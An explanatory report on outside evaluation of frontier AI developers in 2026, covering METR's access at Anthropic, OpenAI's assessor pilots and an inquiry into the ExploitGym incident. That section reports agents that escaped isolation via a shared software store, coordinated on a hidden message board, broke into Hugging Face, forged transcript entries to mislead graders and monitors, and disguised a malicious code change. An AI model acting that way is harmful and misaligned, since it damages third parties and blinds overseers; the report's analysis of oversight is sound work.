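This case differs considerably from the pilot on METR's four criteria. In October 2025 the redactions were small, and METR thought publishing the removed material would have added little or nothing to transparency. A year later the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, as it acknowledged in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet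 immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

A reviewer can fairly easily confirm that a secret figure exists. Weighing conflicting evidence is harder, and experts who see the same material may reach different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants these scientists to see enough evidence to form their own views. They could then tell which evaluators are competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient one. Companies would also learn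 enough about each other's safety methods to try them.

Cotra thinks the rush to verify companies' claims is premature, because most claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. She wants evaluators to put more effort into producing new evidence. METR's November investigation produced some, but METR could share only part of the result. Mother Jones reported that one sceptic of a rapid AI takeoff complained that the report "is missing too much". The magazine also noted that METR's access still depends on company policy, although Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. McCandlish promised Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of the speedup, including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

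## The outside investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with potential harm, but in the summer of 2026, two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research examined a case at OpenAI in which harm had already occurred.

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI intended each AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) to work alone and without internet access. But the agents began leaving each other messages in a shared software store and got onto the internet through it. They then used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

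The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to Hugging Face to get test solutions. Fortune (2026) reported the same motive later that month.

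### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI agreed to the inquiry on 29 July. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

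Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list seven agreed questions. These asked:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did;
- how they reasoned about it;
- whether they concealed it;
- how far they worked together;
- whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

OpenAI requested the last question and set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the investigators covered in practice, since they saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

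The agreement excluded some of the questions that matter most for judging OpenAI. The investigators did not assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit, though it covered only computing. The free access made the investigators dependent on OpenAI. They also needed OpenAI to raise usage limits and remove the cyber filters that had at first interfered with their analysis.

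OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI let them quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement, like METR's similar one in its four-company report, is useful only to readers who trust the people making it.

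OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

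### Getting a complete set of records

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning during one run. They asked for more and received about 200, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had restricted access to. But they could request data, and over the three visits they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

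On the second visit, the investigators tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

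A report based on those transcripts alone would have left out most of the attack. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and collected 1,196 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and the likely author of six more.

With one miss in 100, up to about 4.7 per cent of messages could have come from agents outside the set, at 95 per cent confidence. That is good coverage for an inquiry without direct access to the company's systems, but it applies only to the main board. The agents also communicated elsewhere, though the investigators believe those channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

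Most transcripts also had small gaps. The investigators estimated that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

### The two reports compared

The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it wasn't part of their task. Readers therefore have to compare the two accounts themselves.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | Outside inquiry | Result |
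|---|---|---|---|
| Models involved | Mainly an internal research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | About 95 per cent and 5 per cent of the attacking agents | Confirmed |
| Number of agents | No total in the main text | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | Supplied by the inquiry |
| Apparent motive | In July, to get test solutions; in August, also to satisfy the scoring program | Mainly to learn how the scoring program worked | Partly corrected |
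| Role of the test | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them | Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat | Confirmed |
| Altered records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | False entries in about 7 per cent of transcripts | Unresolved |
| Normal product safeguards | Would have flagged or greatly reduced the behaviour | Outside the agreed scope, though filters would probably have blocked many actions | Unverified |

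The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because a simple text search can identify which agents used the board. The figure of 700 is less certain because an AI model classified which of those agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part.

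The inquiry's most useful correction concerns why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, they were mainly looking for clues about the program that scores ExploitGym tasks. To pass a task, an agent must retrieve a secret string called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

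The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same explanation for why agents kept going after they had the flag, but still calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". OpenAI's longer technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Individual agents may well have had different aims, but the distinction matters for prevention because hiding test answers more carefully would do little to stop an agent that is trying to study its grader.

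The two reports conflict most clearly over the reliability of the records. Some agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts it gave the investigators, but neither report establishes this. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators acknowledged that more skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot.

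OpenAI's report also admits failures that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signals. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the software store, yet cyber tests resumed two days later. A company has little reason to invent such failures, so this part of its account is fairly credible, though nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the list is complete.

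### Why AI agents did most of the reading

The message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at half a minute each would take about 580 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would put in 180 hours, less than a third of that.

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person would need 65,000 hours to read them, about 360 times as long as the investigators had.

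The investigators could have read a random sample instead. Random sampling works well for estimating how common something is, as in the test of 100 messages, but it easily misses rare events. If ten of the 1,300 transcripts contained evidence that agents were deceiving OpenAI's staff, a random sample of 20 would miss all ten about 86 per cent of the time.

The investigators therefore used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. The model read every transcript twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or altering records. It explained each relevant passage and rated the passage's importance from one to five. Other agents then studied and summarised the top-rated passages and some randomly chosen ones. The investigators checked parts of this work by hand.

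The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take more than 33 hours to read at two minutes a page. The investigators didn't have time to go through much of the output from three of the twelve searches.

The investigators acknowledged errors in the AI agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while and expect that others remain. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

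GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators ordered a second review, another AI agent replied that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the agents on the message board had approved the change.

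Using GPT-5.6 Sol in the investigation also created a conflict of interest of sorts, because it was one of the two models under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have avoided this problem, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

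The inquiry's finding that tampering occurred is strong because a person can read the passages the AI identifies and confirm that they show altered records. The count of 96 transcripts is weaker and probably too low, because the search missed tampering by the agent that had founded the message board.

Estimates of how common a behaviour was depend heavily on the instructions. At least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts under a strict definition, and about 50 per cent did under looser definitions that included some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

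The investigation's weakest findings are that something rarely or never happened. The investigators reported that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people and that none tried to alert a human to the attack, but they can't say how many such cases the AI that searched the transcripts missed. The AI also flagged some passages wrongly. Of ten that it flagged as showing an agent considering whether to alert someone, only three to six did. Repeating the search with the same model helps little if the model overlooks the same kind of passage each time. Investigators could measure how often the AI misses cases by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

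Wijk and colleagues concluded that they understood this incident less well than simpler ones that people can examine by hand. But without AI help, they could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time they had.

### METR's proposal for incident investigations

The day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own account of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said investigators should establish the facts of the incident, including the models involved, the safeguards in force, the agents' reasoning, and any deception or collusion. They should also test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

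In the second part, investigators would look for the cause. They would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. METR thought that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access, but that investigators could publish basic facts sooner if they did a narrower one.

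The OpenAI inquiry was the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions closely matched ones in METR's proposal, but the inquiry left out the entire search for causes, the question of worse behaviour, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI studied the causes itself and concluded that training had rewarded some similar behaviour, including cheating and unauthorised communication between agents. This explanation is plausible, but no outsider has checked it against the training data.

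A commenter on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can subpoena evidence. The commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms, not the investigators for accepting them, and suggested that legislators should consider compulsory investigations of sufficiently severe incidents. The investigators thought the investigation had set an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI kept adding data when the investigators showed that something was missing, but it could have refused.

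### An inquiry after an incident and an audit before one

Investigators can work backwards from a known failure after a breach, while an auditor who comes in beforehand must guess where to look. The investigators may find a route that nobody would have thought to test, such as agents passing notes through a software store.

If an auditor had asked OpenAI in June whether the ExploitGym agents had direct internet access, the correct answer would have been no. That answer would have remained correct throughout the attack, because the agents reached the internet through a shared service. The finding would have been close to an abstraction error, since it was true of the test environment but not of the systems around it.

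A broader audit could still have helped. AAL-2 auditors, who review past incidents and interview staff, might have learned what one team had seen in late May and asked why the people responsible for incidents hadn't recognised its importance. They could also have checked who had the authority to stop a test. These are ordinary management questions, and answering them doesn't require predicting exactly how the agents will misbehave.

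Evidence can also be lost or altered before investigators see it. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which cleared an earlier message board. It wrote that it had preserved the old system's storage, so those messages may survive, but the investigators worked with the later board. OpenAI copied that board on 20 July, after agents had again gained administrator rights and could have altered it. The investigators thought material changes were unlikely but couldn't rule them out. They would have had better evidence if an auditor had required secure logs in advance.

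A single incident also cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. The investigators studied agents that OpenAI had selected because they used the message board, so the 90 per cent participation rate is not evidence of how agents behave in other settings. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs would take repeated tests under controlled conditions, as in an ordinary evaluation.

### OpenAI's response

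OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". One of the investigators used the same phrase in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last warning.

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model and locked away its weights. It also announced stricter limits on internet access, stronger isolation for risky tests and more alignment training. Automated monitors would read the reasoning of agents connected to tools, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they would be expected to pause the activity.

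OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is easier to make in hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. An outsider could test the claim by running the monitors on cases their designers hadn't seen. The August inquiry had no authority to run such a test, and OpenAI signed its pilot agreements with four outside assessors only later.

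## METR's employee-level access at Anthropic

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies and pledged that Anthropic would admit them. OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

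Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An inspector who is there daily can watch how staff make decisions and doesn't have to rely on documents the bank prepares for a visit. But bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank can't remove them. No regulator backs Anthropic's evaluators, so their freedom to publish depends on what the company agrees to.

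### Negotiations over publication

The talks were harder than the September statements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

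The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators, which would make it harder for staff to speak candidly to them. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, companies would then have to compete for the same evaluators, and nobody could compare two companies from the inside at once.

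Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

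On 14 October METR published the terms it wanted. According to Reuters, METR asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. METR accepted that companies would remove some material, but wanted to be able to tell readers when they had done so and whether its findings depended on what was missing. The researchers' open letter of September went further and called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

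### The terms announced on 15 October

The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the removed text. Anthropic had a veto when METR reviewed the company's risk reports that spring.

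News reports differ on the restrictions that apply to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (how the model is built). Reuters wrote that all three remain off limits to METR, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the same story, listed them as things Anthropic could redact, and included only "certain" architecture details. The difference matters because METR can still judge the importance of information it can read but not publish, while nobody outside Anthropic can do so if METR can't read it.

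METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

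SecureBio, which published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom once this review is finished. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one. Anthropic told Reuters that it wants approval rights while new evaluators learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. That is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on drafts, but it can correct a newcomer's mistakes without the power to block publication.

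The position of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is less clear. In September Anthropic announced that Faculty would be its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work would include adversarial testing and checking whether models behave as intended. By mid-October Anthropic was describing all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

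### An unfavourable finding under these terms

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, admits six evaluators on METR's terms. Larkfield's risk report states that an automated monitor reads everything its internal AI agents do. One evaluator compares two sets of logs and sees that agents ran 40,000 sessions in September, while the monitor recorded 35,000. She asks an engineer, who explains that the newest model has an unusual design and the monitor can't read some of its output. All 5,000 missing sessions came from that model, which Larkfield has had the least time to study.

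The evaluators write that the monitor missed one session in eight for a month, describe the design that caused the problem, and say that the risk report was wrong. Larkfield can't veto this finding because it concerns Larkfield's risks and practices. Instead, it asks to redact the description of the model's design, which clearly belongs to the architecture category, and the number of sessions, which Larkfield says would show competitors how heavily it uses AI agents. The evaluators object to the second redaction because the number isn't customer data, legal advice or architecture.

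If Larkfield insists, somebody has to decide whether the number fits an agreed category. Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms doesn't mention an arbitrator. The evaluators can still publish a report saying that the monitor missed a substantial share of sessions, that Larkfield removed the figure, and that they consider the removal unjustified because the figure affected their conclusion. Readers would then know that the risk report was wrong, but not whether the monitor had missed 12 per cent of sessions or 60 per cent.

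A first-tier evaluator would need Larkfield's approval to publish any of this, and might never have seen the logs. Even under METR's terms, Larkfield could drag out the dispute until the model was obsolete, which is one reason METR asks for timely publication.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

METR's most important publication from inside Anthropic so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It describes the wider investigation behind the November review, but it doesn't test the October terms. The work began on 12 August, and Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that it was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader right than the one it announced in October.

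METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews and examined records of training compute, staff numbers, code production and spending on AI agents. As usual, METR took no payment but had free access to the company's models, which it used here mostly for data analysis.

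Anthropic still set some limits. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information because it was too sensitive, as METR explained in a passage quoted by thezvi. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. They probably understood the data better than any outsider could, but their involvement meant that METR was partly relying on the company to measure itself.

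METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it takes METR's way of analysing the benchmarks as given. Other reasonable choices produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure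 nearer 1.3 or 3. The project team disagreed somewhat, and uncutnews.ch's translation attributes that judgement to "most" of its members.

METR's speedup figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there had been a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The internal scores make that argument much harder to defend.

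It is less certain that AI caused the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without any help from AI.

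Employees reported far larger effects in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into progress for the whole company. For example, a ten-week research project might involve five weeks of staff work and five weeks of waiting for experiments to run. Doing the staff work 12 times faster would shorten the project to almost five and a half weeks, making it less than twice as fast.

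METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within a year, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments, and found no significant bottleneck. It wasn't confident in this result, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't assess the finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The speedup might also be smaller in ordinary work than on benchmarks, since the index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speedup look larger. METR also noted that the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

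METR questioned how Anthropic had applied its early-warning threshold. It also concluded, KSL reported, that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra, who wasn't on the project team, went further than her METR colleagues. Based on their report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the models appeared to have already crossed the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

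McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had "complete independence" in forming them. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He didn't address the criticism of the risk report in that statement.

The publication of these findings is some evidence that Anthropic will tolerate criticism. But Anthropic was planning its share sale for the same month, and investors may welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast. Publishing an account of a serious security failure would better test Anthropic's tolerance. Anthropic had disclosed several incidents over the summer in which its models broke into real systems, and METR's right to publish covers incidents. The Indian Express mentions a separate METR probe into hacking incidents involving AI agents. As of 23 November, METR's list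 of updates contained no report on Anthropic's incidents, although the list is incomplete and also omits the acceleration assessment.

### Six people and a revocable invitation

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison with banking is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive, telling the magazine that METR's access was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

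The acceleration assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Working full-time for 48 weeks a year, the six evaluators would have 288 person-weeks, enough for roughly ten investigations of that size. Krell is right that they can't examine the whole company, but ten detailed investigations a year would still be far more than any outsider has done at a frontier developer. Much would depend on whether METR chooses the questions. METR can probably afford more staff, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

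Because METR is funded by donations, it also doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, but it does need their permission. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" and know "that it comes at a cost". An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. Concern about discouraging companies similarly affected the drafting of the Hugging Face inquiry.

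Anthropic chose METR, and no regulator can stop it from ending the arrangement. In METR's four-company pilot earlier in 2026, a company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers of the report couldn't have known whether a fifth company had started and then left. People would notice if METR's six evaluators left Anthropic, though, because Anthropic has announced their presence. Embarrassment would probably discourage Anthropic from ending the arrangement over a single finding, but it might not be enough if a finding threatened the share sale or a major release.

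The excluded information could matter a great deal for risk. Customer conversations can show whether safeguards work in real use. An internal investigation directed by lawyers may be legally privileged, so METR might never see the most candid account of an incident. Architecture matters because METR and the companies rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning to detect deception. A new design that let the model do more of its thinking in a form people can't read would weaken this check, and an evaluator would need to know about it.

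Anthropic has legitimate reasons for all three exclusions. Customers haven't agreed to let METR read their conversations, for instance, and a leaked design could help competitors build equally dangerous models. METR could ask for samples with the names removed, or for a signed statement that no design change has made the reasoning harder to read, though METR would then be relying on an attestation again.

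After the November report, thezvi suggested that Congress subpoena the full version, which was about 100 pages long. Legislators could then read the evidence behind METR's conclusions without Anthropic having to disclose it to competitors.

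## OpenAI's pilot agreements with four assessors

OpenAI made much the same promise as Anthropic, then agreed to give assessors less access than it had promised. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Transluce, a non-profit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

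The agreements still go further than OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explained that outside assessors signed confidentiality agreements and that the company reviewed and approved anything they published. OpenAI offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the result. OpenAI's published contract extracts treated anything an assessor discovered through an unreleased model as confidential. One extract also made the contract's terms confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not freely tell readers about the limits on its work.

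OpenAI published new principles for assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they included time before publication to fix the problems assessors find. In November the company presented the four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that AI executives had signed in late September. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI cited the Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but he thought the company appeared to be retreating.

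### Four different assessments

Each agreement has its own terms. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training, and reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert OpenAI's controls, and would OpenAI notice? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems during training? |
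| Staff and duration | Six people, four months | Resources agreed with OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks from early December | Interpretability researchers |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
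| Exclusions | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; staff OpenAI hasn't approved | Other training runs, in the first phase | Any further material that OpenAI declines to provide | Few details announced |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
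| Main audience | The public | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the most precisely defined task. If its six people work full time, they will spend about 100 person-weeks on four claims, nearly four times as much as METR spent on its acceleration assessment at Anthropic. Narrow claims are easier to assess well than the general question of whether OpenAI is safe.

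METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected. The largest run is a sensible choice because new kinds of misbehaviour may well appear there first, but the results won't show what happened in other runs. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

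Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests rather than its models. If the tests miss deception, good scores on them mean little, so Transluce's findings could affect how much weight readers give to future system cards. But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will study at least one of them. If it found a serious fault in an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and its board would learn about it, but the public would not.

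Goodfire will give its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that has been a takeover target is poorly placed to reassure the public about the would-be buyer. Debugging a training run also doesn't by itself test any claim OpenAI has made.

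### The shared protocols

OpenAI's announcement also contains protocols for embedded assessments in general. They cover scoping, a secure on-site environment, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and publication.

In scoping, OpenAI and the assessor agree on the questions and the material before work starts, and they can revise both as the assessor learns more. Transluce can ask for additional access at any time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Publishing this discourages OpenAI from refusing requests for petty reasons, because readers will see the refusals.

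Assessors work on OpenAI's premises, and in Transluce's case OpenAI supplies the devices, computing power and a temporary workspace. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it makes the assessors dependent on equipment that OpenAI controls, and the company could probably see what they search for. Transluce may bring some of its own software and tests, and it takes no payment. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is normal for sensitive work, though it would also let a company exclude a critic on a pretext.

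Transluce first raises disputes with its contact person at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted report, so people with authority over OpenAI can see evidence that the company has withheld from the public. However, the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and an assessor who loses there has no outside body to appeal to.

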